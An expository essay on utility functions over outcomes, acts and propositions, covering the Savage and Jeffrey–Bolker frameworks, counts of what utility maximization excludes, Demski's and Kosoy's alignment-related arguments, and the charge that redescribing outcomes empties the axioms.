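# Utility functions over arbitrary propositions: what they can express and what they rule out

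## What utility is assigned to, and what a utility function can rule out

A utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might care about, with higher numbers for the things the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe and predict choices, philosophers use them to state what rational choice requires, and researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use them to reason about how a capable machine would behave. The numbers may be assigned to a short list of results, such as sums of money, or to anything that could be true, including what the agent did and what else it might have done. Some preferences fit no utility function over a short list, but so many fit one over a very long list that saying an agent maximizes utility may tell us little.

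Most acts have uncertain results, so utilities have to combine with probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σₒ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o ranges over the outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and Pₐ(o) is the probability of o supposing the agent performs A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. A walker who takes it stays dry but has to carry it, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. A walker who leaves it at home gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry with nothing to carry if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximizes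 expected utility takes it.

If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order but the recommendation flips, because leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Choice under uncertainty therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes. The zero point and the unit don't matter, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

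### Lotteries, acts and propositions

An outcome, which some authors call a consequence, is whatever the utility function assigns numbers to in a given model. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the outcomes to be prizes and defined preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to the prizes. The probabilities are given in advance, as in roulette, and any mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses three holidays to show how such mixtures turn a ranking into a measurement. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75.

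Few decisions come with known probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage set out to recover these from the agent's preferences too. His theory has states of the world, which the agent cannot control, and consequences, which carry the utility. An act is any assignment of a consequence to each state. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather. The agent needs preferences over every act, and just three consequences and ten states give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. These include acts nobody could perform, such as one that yields a miserable wet stroll whatever the weather. Savage also needed each consequence to be equally good in every state. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the modeller has to replace "I drink lemonade" with "I drink lemonade in hot weather".

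In 1965, Richard Jeffrey dropped the division between acts, states and consequences and assigned both probability and utility to propositions, which are anything that can be true or false. These propositions form a Boolean algebra, a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". Jeffrey called a proposition's utility its desirability and defined it as the expected utility given that the proposition is true, so "I take the umbrella" has a desirability in the same way that "it rains on Sunday" does.

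### What a representation theorem shows

In everyday use, the calculation starts with probabilities and utilities and ends with a preference. As Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, the standard justification instead starts with preferences and constructs the numbers from them. It relies on a representation theorem, which proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some utility function (and, for Savage and Jeffrey, some probability function) ranks the options by expected utility exactly as the agent does.

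In the simplest related theorem, which involves no probabilities, a utility function that matches the agent's ranking of a finite set of options exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern add two axioms for lotteries. Under Continuity, if Bangkok ranks between Amsterdam and Cardiff, some mixture of Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good as Bangkok. Under Independence, an agent who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam must also prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to one between Amsterdam and Cardiff, since the two tosses differ only in the half that is not Cardiff. Preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function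 on the prizes represents them by expected utility. A claim of expected utility maximization therefore forbids exactly what the axioms forbid. The "only if" half matters most for measuring content, because it shows that the claim forbids nothing more.

Every such theorem applies a set of axioms to a domain, and the best-known theorems differ in both, as *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* observes. The domain is easy to overlook because Transitivity is written the same way whatever A, B and C stand for. But an axiom prohibits nothing until someone has settled which options count as the same. A woman who picks lemonade over cocoa on Saturday and cocoa over lemonade on Sunday has reversed a preference if the options are just the two drinks. If the options are drinks in a certain kind of weather, and Saturday was hot and Sunday cold, her choices are consistent. Splitting one outcome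 into several in this way is called redescription, and decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it saves the axioms from counterexamples or leaves them with nothing to prohibit.

A representation theorem also leaves open how the agent makes its choices. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg note that a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller, although it isn't one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes as an expected utility maximizer who swaps his beliefs and desires for Moriarty's while his preferences stay the same. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although these no longer describe his mind. The claim that an agent contains a utility function and a planner is therefore stronger than the claim that its behaviour fits some utility function. A planner is the procedure that turns a utility function into actions,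 for instance by computing the expected utility of each available act and choosing the act with the highest. Counting patterns of choice, as below, bears only on the claim about behaviour.

### Counting what a utility function excludes

Expressiveness is the range of preferences or behaviours that a class of utility functions can represent. Informativeness is how much a claim of utility maximization excludes, and it is zero if every possible behaviour fits. If the set of possible behaviours is fixed, every behaviour added to the class's range is one that the claim no longer excludes. Karl Popper identified the empirical content of a theory with what it prohibits, but *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) notes that Popper obtained only a partial order, so many pairs of theories cannot be ranked. In 1991, Reinhard Selten proposed a numerical measure, which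 *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) describes as the fraction of possible data sets that a model can explain exactly. A smaller fraction means that the model excludes more.

Suppose an agent must choose one option from each pair among A, B and C. Each of the three choices has two possible answers, so there are 2³ = 8 patterns. *Measurements of Rationality*, a study that tested Transitivity with seven such triples of choices, lists the six patterns that obey the axiom, one for each way of ranking three options. The other two are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the same loop in reverse. No utility function on the options can produce either cycle. The first, for example, would require A to have a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

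With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which can go either way, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns. Each of the n! rankings without ties gives a different pattern, because any two rankings disagree about at least one pair, so n! of the patterns fit a utility function.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
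| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

With ten options, only about one in 9.7 million possible patterns of pairwise choices fits a utility function without ties. *Extracting preference relations from data* notes that in experiments of this type, forcing a choice between every pair makes the answers complete by construction, so only Transitivity rules patterns out. But if an agent may give every option the same utility and then pick either member of a pair, every pattern fits.

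Expected utility excludes more than a bare ranking does. If the traveller chooses between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and then between the two coin tosses, one for Bangkok or Cardiff and the other for Amsterdam or Cardiff, four patterns of choice are possible. A utility function that can assign any numbers to the four prospects fits all four patterns. Independence permits only two of them, in which the traveller chooses either Bangkok and the toss that includes Bangkok, or Amsterdam and the toss that includes Amsterdam.

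The share describes a complete set of answers, but one can also ask how many answers can come in before any could conflict with the hypothesis. Machine learning measures this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which *Recovering utility* (2023) defines for preferences as the largest number of choices that a class of utility functions can rationalize whatever those choices turn out to be. For strict rankings of n options, it is n − 1. With five options, the questions "A or B", "B or C", "C or D" and "D or E" link all five without closing a loop, so any answers fit some ranking. A fifth question about the same options closes a loop, and some answers then form a cycle. If every question brings new options, no loop closes and behaviour can't contradict the hypothesis. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) reports that for many common spaces of alternatives, every finite set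 of observations perfectly fits some preference. Expected utility is again easier to test, as the same paper cites a proof by Basu and Echenique that its VC dimension is finite.

These counts give every conceivable pattern the same weight and treat every utility function as an equally good candidate. Fudenberg and colleagues made the first choice explicit by having the analyst specify which data are conceivable. They then generated random valuations of 50 money lotteries, requiring only that a plainly better lottery be worth more, and tried to fit them with cumulative prospect theory, a rival to expected utility in which people distort probabilities. The theory fitted these random valuations quite well with only three free parameters. Their measure averages the model's error relative to a naive benchmark's, so 0 means the model fits everything and 1 means it does no better than the benchmark.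 *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives the theory a low score, 0.28, on two-prize lotteries.

The second choice may matter more. Einsiedler compared expected utility, cumulative prospect theory and disappointment aversion on how people value two-prize lotteries. Selten's fraction cannot distinguish these theories, because the predictions of a formula with a few parameters fill zero volume in the space of possible answers, so every theory scores as maximally restrictive. On a measure based on distance, the formulas alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, but limiting their parameters to values that economists consider plausible excluded most of what remained. These findings concern small gambles for money, and extending them to utilities on arbitrary propositions would require further argument. They do suggest that a very expressive class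 of utility functions might still be informative if some of its members are far more probable than others.

### Agents that act over time

Pairwise choices are a small part of behaviour, and describing an agent that acts repeatedly takes two more terms. A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, such as "saw clouds, took the umbrella, saw sun, left the umbrella". A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, such as "take the umbrella whenever there are clouds". The number of policies grows quickly. With two kinds of weather, two actions and two days, the agent must act after 2 possible histories on the first day and 8 on the second, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

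The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a short description, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost always needs about a million bits. Utility functions also differ in description length. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers an agent whose basic desires concern ten logically independent propositions. These combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and specifying the agent's utilities may take a separate number for each combination. If the utility of a combination is the sum of values for its parts, twenty numbers are enough, one for each proposition and one for each negation. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If each extra bit halves the weight, a utility function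 that takes 10 bits to describe gets 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

The shares in the table assume a fixed list of options. Adding options lowers the share if the agent faces every pair. Describing the options more finely can raise it, because "B when the alternative was A" and "B when the alternative was C" can have different utilities. Utilities can also be assigned to whole histories. For example, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent does what its policy prescribes and 0 to all others.

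## The case for propositions as the objects of utility

A history records everything an agent does and observes, but people seldom have opinions about anything so complete. A traveller can welcome the news that a flight is on time without imagining the rest of the week. Jeffrey's theory starts with attitudes like this. An agent can have them towards anything it can consider, and never has to evaluate a complete history.

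### The search for final outcomes

Savage's theory needs consequences whose value doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Broome (1990) raises a strong objection in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, using Savage's own example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, so the value of the swim depends on how likely cramp is. A swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely drowning is, and so on. Broome grants that a complete possible world, which leaves nothing open, could serve as a final outcome, but no agent has ever considered one in full.

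Adding detail to the consequences creates a different problem, because Savage's agent must then rank impossible acts. Once "I drink lemonade" becomes "I drink lemonade in hot weather", some acts yield lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. With two drinks and two kinds of weather, there are 4 consequences and 4² = 16 acts, of which only 4 are consistent. With two drinks and ten kinds of weather, only one act in ten billion is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in Savage's framework, because the detail that keeps each consequence equally good in every state also adds impossible acts to the ranking.

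Savage also relies on the Sure-Thing Principle, under which an agent comparing two acts ignores the states in which they have the same consequence. The principle is reasonable only if the choice of act doesn't change the probabilities of the states. A smoker who is deciding whether to quit can't treat "I live to 80" as a state, because smoking makes it less likely. The modeller has to use other states, such as how the smoker's body would react to tobacco. Savage wanted to derive an agent's beliefs from preferences, but to choose suitable states, the modeller must already know which ones the agent considers independent of the choice.

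Jeffrey's theory treats "I quit smoking" as a proposition, so a smoker's probability of reaching 80 can be higher given quitting than given smoking. Agents don't have to rank impossible options, such as getting lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. The theory also gives agents probabilities for their own acts, which some philosophers dislike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

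### The desirability axiom

Desirabilities have to fit together in a particular way. If X and Y are incompatible, meaning that they can't both be true, then:

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Here V(X) is the desirability of X and P(X) is its probability, so the right-hand side is an average of two desirabilities, weighted by probability. Suppose a parcel may arrive on Monday, with probability 0.2 and desirability 10, or on Tuesday, with probability 0.3 and desirability 0. The desirability of its arriving on Monday or Tuesday is (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4. It can't be 12, because the agent would then rather hear "Monday or Tuesday" than "Monday", although Monday is the best thing the vaguer news could turn out to mean. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) sums this up in the slogan that no prospect is better than its best realization or worse than its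 worst.

The formula also covers acts. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home either leaves it and meets rain or leaves it and doesn't. Averaging the values of these two cases gives the act a value of 4, as before, provided that 0.6 is the probability of rain given that the walker leaves the umbrella.

The axiom limits the patterns of preference that a utility function on all propositions can express. In an algebra with ten atoms, which are its most specific propositions, every proposition except the contradiction is a disjunction of one or more atoms, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 of them. Without the axiom, all 1,023 utilities could be chosen independently. Once the probabilities are given, the axiom leaves only the utilities of the ten atoms free, and the other 1,013 are weighted averages of those.

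Splitting one atom into two raises the number of propositions to 2,047 but adds only one desirability that the agent can set freely. If the old atom had a desirability of 10 and its two halves are equally likely, setting one half to 14 fixes the other at 6. The framework therefore becomes more expressive when the agent draws more distinctions, but not when it joins existing ones with "or".

The axiom restricts preferences even if an observer knows neither the probabilities nor the desirabilities. Three atoms produce seven propositions, which can be ranked without ties in 7! = 5,040 ways. Only 24 of these rankings, about 0.5%, fit some combination of probabilities and desirabilities. If the agent could freely assign a desirability to each of the seven propositions, all 5,040 would be possible.

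However, the axiom restricts only attitudes to disjunctions, and choices reveal those only indirectly. The acts open to an agent on one occasion are incompatible with each other, and any ranking of incompatible propositions satisfies the axiom. A customer who can order coffee or tea might also say "surprise me", but that is a third act with its own probabilities of coffee and tea, not the disjunction of the first two. An observer who sees only which act the agent performs will therefore never detect a violation. To detect one, the observer would have to learn how pleased the agent would be at various pieces of news.

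### Bolker's theorem

In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences Jeffrey's formula can represent, and philosophers now often speak of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. Bolker's theorem applies to a Boolean algebra with the contradiction removed. The algebra must be atomless, so every remaining proposition has a more specific one beneath it, as "it rains" has "it rains and the next coin toss lands heads". The algebra therefore contains no complete possible worlds, since these would be atoms. It must also be complete in the mathematical sense, meaning that it contains the disjunction of any set of incompatible propositions, even an infinite one.

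Preferences over these propositions must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy three further axioms. One, averaging, requires that when A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks strictly between them if the agent prefers one to the other, and equal to both if the agent is indifferent. Another, continuity, requires that as a series of propositions closes in on A, their places in the ranking close in on A's place.

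The remaining axiom, Impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B each have a desirability of 4, while C has a desirability of 0 and a probability of 0.2. If A also has a probability of 0.2, "A or C" has a desirability of 2. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" has a desirability of 2.4. The agent is indifferent between the two disjunctions only if A and B are equally likely. Impartiality requires the result of this test to be the same whichever proposition replaces C, as long as it is incompatible with A and B and not exactly as good as they are.

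Broome concedes that this axiom makes sense only to someone who already accepts the averaging formula it helps to prove. Savage's corresponding axiom has the same defect. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk at a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, compares Impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This matters because Jeffrey thought the theory's main virtue was that it did without gambles.

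If preferences meet all these conditions, there are a probability function P and a desirability function V that obey Jeffrey's formula, and V ranks the propositions exactly as the agent does. Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom, because it covers only the disjunction of two propositions, in which each keeps its own probability, and not mixtures in any proportions. For the same reason, Jeffrey's theory permits unbounded utilities, which Savage's does not. In a theory of gambles, we can assign probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, which gives a gamble with infinite utility. We cannot construct this gamble in Jeffrey's theory, because the prizes have whatever probabilities the agent already assigns them.

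The weaker axioms also determine less about the agent. In Savage's theory, preferences settle the probabilities completely and settle the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Bolker's uniqueness theorem is looser. If the proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0, the following replacements leave every preference as it was:

V′(A) = aV(A) / [cV(A) + 1]

P′(A) = P(A) × [cV(A) + 1]

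The number a must be positive and only changes the unit. The number c can take any value that keeps cV(A) + 1 above zero for every proposition A. Suppose that rain and dry weather each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of −1 and 1 respectively. Setting a = 1 and c = 0.5 changes the probability and desirability of dry weather to 0.75 and 2/3, and those of rain to 0.25 and −2. The table splits dry weather into warm and cold and applies the same change to all seven propositions.

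| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and warm | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Dry | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Dry and cold | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Dry or rain (certain) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dry and warm, or rain | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.70 | −0.14 |
| Dry and cold, or rain | 0.75 | −0.53 | 0.55 | −0.73 |
| Rain | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −2.00 |

Both descriptions rank the seven propositions in the same order, although the agent in the first thinks rain as likely as not, while the agent in the second thinks it unlikely but minds it twice as much. Other values of c give rain any probability between 0 and about 0.81. Savage could tell these agents apart by letting them bet on either rain or dry weather for the same prize. If they valued the prize equally in both, the first agent would be indifferent and the second would bet on dry weather. But such bets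 assign prizes to states freely, and Jeffrey's agent need not have preferences about them.

The extra looseness is a single number, c, which must be 0 if the desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any other value would make cV(A) + 1 zero or negative for some proposition A. So for many agents, a complete list of preferences over propositions does not determine what the agent believes or how strongly it cares. This makes it less definite which utility function an agent has, but it does not make the axioms any easier to satisfy.

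### Demski's argument against utility on worlds

Researchers in AI alignment took up the theory for a different reason. An artificial agent has limited computing power and may be unable to compute a function of complete worlds. Abram Demski (2020) develops this point in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, which argues against a view it calls reductive utility. On that view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, its utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and some program can compute that number to any desired accuracy. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function must determine beauty from an arrangement of quarks.

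Demski proposes starting from what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. A conventional theorist defines utility on worlds and computes the expected utility of an event, such as rain tomorrow, by averaging over the worlds in which it happens. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent evaluates the event directly, but the values of its parts must average to the value of the whole. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

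The main example is a button that the agent can press on any day. Pressing it at some time is worth 10, never pressing it is worth −10, and the day makes no difference. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. A program that computes the utility of a world can read only finitely many digits before it answers. If the string begins with a million zeros, the utility might still be 10 or −10, so the program would have to keep reading. It would never halt on a string of all zeros. These preferences are easy to state and understand, but no computable function on worlds represents them.

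An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will press the button at some time. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never will, and divides the other half among the days, with 1/4 for the first, 1/8 for the second and so on. After n days without a press, the probability of an eventual press is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). The agent's expected utility is therefore easy to compute. It starts at 0 and drops to about −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and −7.8 after three. Pressing the button immediately guarantees 10, so the agent would do that.

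Demski would go further and replace the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that a reasoner with limited computing power has not yet settled. The agent could then update its expectations in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit through a series of bets. It may have no utility function, only an uncertain quantity that it keeps estimating. Logical induction does not guarantee good behaviour. If waiting brings some benefit, the agent may put off pressing the button for ever while still believing that it will eventually press it, because logical induction does not ensure that beliefs about uncomputable questions become correct. Demski regards this as an unsolved alignment problem.

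### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, later reviewed the post and found the case weak. Kosoy agrees that the choice of domain is a real problem. An agent whose utility function applies to configurations of quarks would need a new domain if physicists discovered that quarks don't exist, so it seems better to define preferences on human welfare or paperclips directly. But Kosoy thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework gives at most a hint of how to do this. Demski would need to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change the propositions' desirabilities, and prove that an agent built this way behaves well. Kosoy also thinks the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps a utility function and handles changes in physics by replacing the ordinary probabilistic expectation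 with a different kind, though it requires a restriction called the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, given how little researchers understand about agents with computable ones. The review also gives a counterexample to the claim that evaluating events makes the button problem manageable. Suppose that coin flips select a random computer program at the beginning of time, and that someone presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. Over any finite number of days, the probabilities of a press are easy to compute and the outcomes are easy to sample. But the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. Running more programs for longer gives better lower bounds, but there is no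 general way to compute how far below Ω they are. The expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too.

Demski's button agent had a simple probability distribution, but Kosoy's example shows that some other computable distributions make the desirability of even a simple proposition uncomputable. An agent that evaluates events can therefore sometimes compute its utilities when it could not compute a utility for each world, but not always. Logical induction might supply usable estimates where exact values cannot be computed, though Kosoy was not convinced that it would.

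### Whether the two frameworks describe the same agents

Commenters on Demski's post also disputed whether defining utility without worlds changes the range of possible agents. Given a probability distribution and a utility function on worlds, the desirability of each proposition with positive probability is the expected utility given that the proposition is true, and these desirabilities obey Jeffrey's axiom. Going from propositions to worlds is harder because an atomless algebra has no worlds to assign utilities to. Worlds are then usually defined as ultrafilters, which are maximal consistent collections of propositions, but the standard proof that ultrafilters exist doesn't show how to construct one.

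Demski argued that the two frameworks may describe the same agents in principle but not the same computable agents. The button example supports this, since the agent can compute its expectations even though no computable utility function on endless strings produces them. An objector replied that Demski had picked a bad set of worlds. If only one button matters, two worlds are enough, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", and a utility function on two worlds is trivially computable. Demski answered that the agent perceives days, so two worlds can't represent what it sees. One could also add a small reward for how each day goes, which two worlds can't represent either. And if utility applies only to a coarse summary of what the agent has beliefs about, the objector has abandoned utility on complete worlds.

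Both sides would have the agent do the same calculation, which makes their disagreement look smaller. Whether utility applies to two outcomes or to propositions, the agent works out the probability that it will ever press the button and multiplies it by the utility. In Kosoy's example this probability is uncomputable, so the agent can't finish the calculation in either framework. Defining utility over complete worlds does create an unnecessary obstacle for some agents, but the hardest part of the problem is forming beliefs, and changing the objects of utility doesn't remove it. Demski later acknowledged setting up a false dichotomy for the sake of illustration. The post had combined three separate claims: that beliefs can apply directly to events, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities seem less strange once they do.

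### Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker compared again

The debate resumed with Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), who treat the agent as part of the physical world in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They want a theory that is rich, meaning it includes every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, and austere, meaning it leaves out whatever the agent thinks impossible. They argue that Savage's theory is neither, because it gives the agent no probability for "I choose this act" and requires the agent to rank absurd acts, such as one that brings about a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory includes the proposition about choice and leaves out those acts.

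In defence of Savage, one commenter on the post by Herrmann and colleagues pointed out that his terms are flexible. A state can be anything that combines with an act to give a consequence, so a modeller can include facts about the agent. The same commenter asked whether Jeffrey–Bolker needs stronger assumptions than Savage, since the agent must have preferences over a much more structured set of objects. Savage's theory can also use fewer impossible acts. His proof used constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state, but Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, obtained essentially the same result with only two of them.

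Another example concerns which sentences count as propositions. An agent wakes on seven successive days, picks one of two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forgets the day. Chance decides where the money goes on the first day. On every later day, the money goes into the envelope the agent did not pick the day before. The agent cannot randomize, so it makes the same choice each time and can win only on the first day. If it gives a probability of 1/2 to "the money is in envelope 1 today", it expects to win $350 over the week by always picking envelope 1, but the true expectation is $50. If it thinks envelope 2 is more likely, it picks envelope 2 every day, and from the second day the money is in envelope 1. The commenter who proposed the example concluded that "the money is in envelope 1 today" does not express a proposition with a probability. Herrmann and colleagues replied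 that "today" needs a precise meaning first, and that their framework represents whatever probabilities the agent has, whether or not they are sensible. Like Kosoy's complaint about the missing language, the example shows that "whatever the agent can think about" does not yet define a domain.

The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory concerns acts that are evidence of something they don't cause. *Decision*, a chapter in which Jeffrey returns to the theory, describes these as cases where an agent sees an act as a mere symptom of a condition that the agent would promote or prevent if possible. Broome illustrates the objection with twins who think alike and must separately choose whether to act nicely or nastily. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. If each twin is 90% sure that the other will make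 the same choice, acting nicely has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 and acting nastily has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, so the theory favors acting nicely. Yet neither twin's choice affects the other's, and whatever the other does, acting nastily brings 1 or 2 more. Most people who consider the case conclude that a selfish twin should act nastily.

Broome replies that the theory is correct about value even if it is wrong about choice. A twin who learned that she was about to act nicely would have good reason to be pleased, because her sister would probably do the same. Herrmann and colleagues similarly distinguish a framework for representing beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing. Evidential decision theory is the rule of performing the act with the highest desirability. Causal decision theory changes how the probabilities respond to a hypothetical act, and it can also be formulated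 within the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. Assigning utilities to propositions therefore leaves open which act is rational. An agent whose choices don't maximize desirability may be following a different rule, so a test of the theory against behaviour must specify the rule as well as the domain.

Bradley argues that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are compatible because each covers part of a larger domain, which contains both ordinary propositions and conditional prospects such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip is off". One of Savage's acts is a bundle of these prospects: if it rains, the walker has a miserable wet stroll, and if it doesn't, a comfortable one. Savage's formula evaluates such bundles, and Jeffrey's evaluates disjunctions. Preferences over the larger domain also determine the agent's probabilities uniquely and the desirabilities up to a choice of scale, which Bolker's result does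 not guarantee.

The agent then needs attitudes to conditionals, perhaps including ones about what would have happened, and conditionals don't behave like other propositions. Bradley holds that a rational degree of belief in "if X then Y" equals the probability of Y given X. David Lewis and others proved that this equation can't hold in general if conditionals have ordinary probabilities and obey Boolean logic. Bradley keeps the equation and gives up the assumption that conditionals meet both conditions, so the prospects that make an agent's probabilities unique lie outside the Boolean algebra on which Jeffrey defined desirability.

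## The charge that finer outcomes make the axioms empty

When utility applies to propositions, "I stay at home" can have lower utility if the alternative was a mountaineering trip than if it was a weekend in Rome, and agents do care about such differences. But if any difference between two situations may count as a difference in outcome, no preferences can violate an axiom, because anyone accused of a violation can reply that the outcomes weren't the same.

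Decision theorists have made this charge since the first counterexamples to expected utility appeared. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) collects several versions of it. Howard Raiffa objected in 1968 that after one such redescription "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret consequences, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints", meaning that it could neither predict choices nor criticize them. MacCrimmon and Larsson warned in 1979 that if we redefined the consequences after every apparent violation of one of Savage's postulates, the postulate would become a tautology.

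### Maurice's holiday and Sen's cake

Broome's standard example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't consider it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees that choice as cultured. His preferences form a cycle, so no utility function on the three options can represent them.

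The cycle disappears if we count "home" as two different outcomes, depending on what Maurice refused. If home after refusing Rome has a utility of 4, Rome 3, mountaineering 2 and home after refusing mountaineering 1, all three of his choices maximize utility. The new ranking also compares some outcomes that Maurice can never choose between. He can't choose between mountaineering and "home after refusing Rome", because if mountaineering is on offer, staying home means refusing mountaineering.

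Maurice has an intelligible reason for his choices, but the method works just as well without one. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) invents an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he dislikes buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Replacing "Fiat" with "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" makes his preferences transitive. We can also label every option with the alternative to it, which turns five options into twenty outcomes. Each outcome occurs in only one choice, so we can assign 1 to whatever the agent chose and 0 to whatever it refused. All 1,024 patterns of choice between pairs of the five options then fit a utility function, compared with 120 without the labels.

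Broome used this result against moderate Humeanism, the view that no preference is irrational by itself and that reason forbids only inconsistent combinations. Mamou (2018) sets out the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Rational preferences must be transitive, and Maurice seems rational, so we split his outcomes. But if we may split outcomes however we like, transitivity forbids nothing. We could prevent this by refusing to recognize some distinctions, or by requiring agents to be indifferent between some of the outcomes we distinguish. Either remedy condemns particular preferences, which a moderate Humean cannot do. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either allow every pattern of practical preference or give up Humeanism. He rejects Humeanism and distinguishes outcomes only where the difference makes it rational to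 prefer one to the other.

In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. When a large slice is also offered, she takes the medium one. This violates the contraction property, which requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. The property is more basic than transitivity, because no preference relation between pairs of options, transitive or not, can account for choices that violate it.

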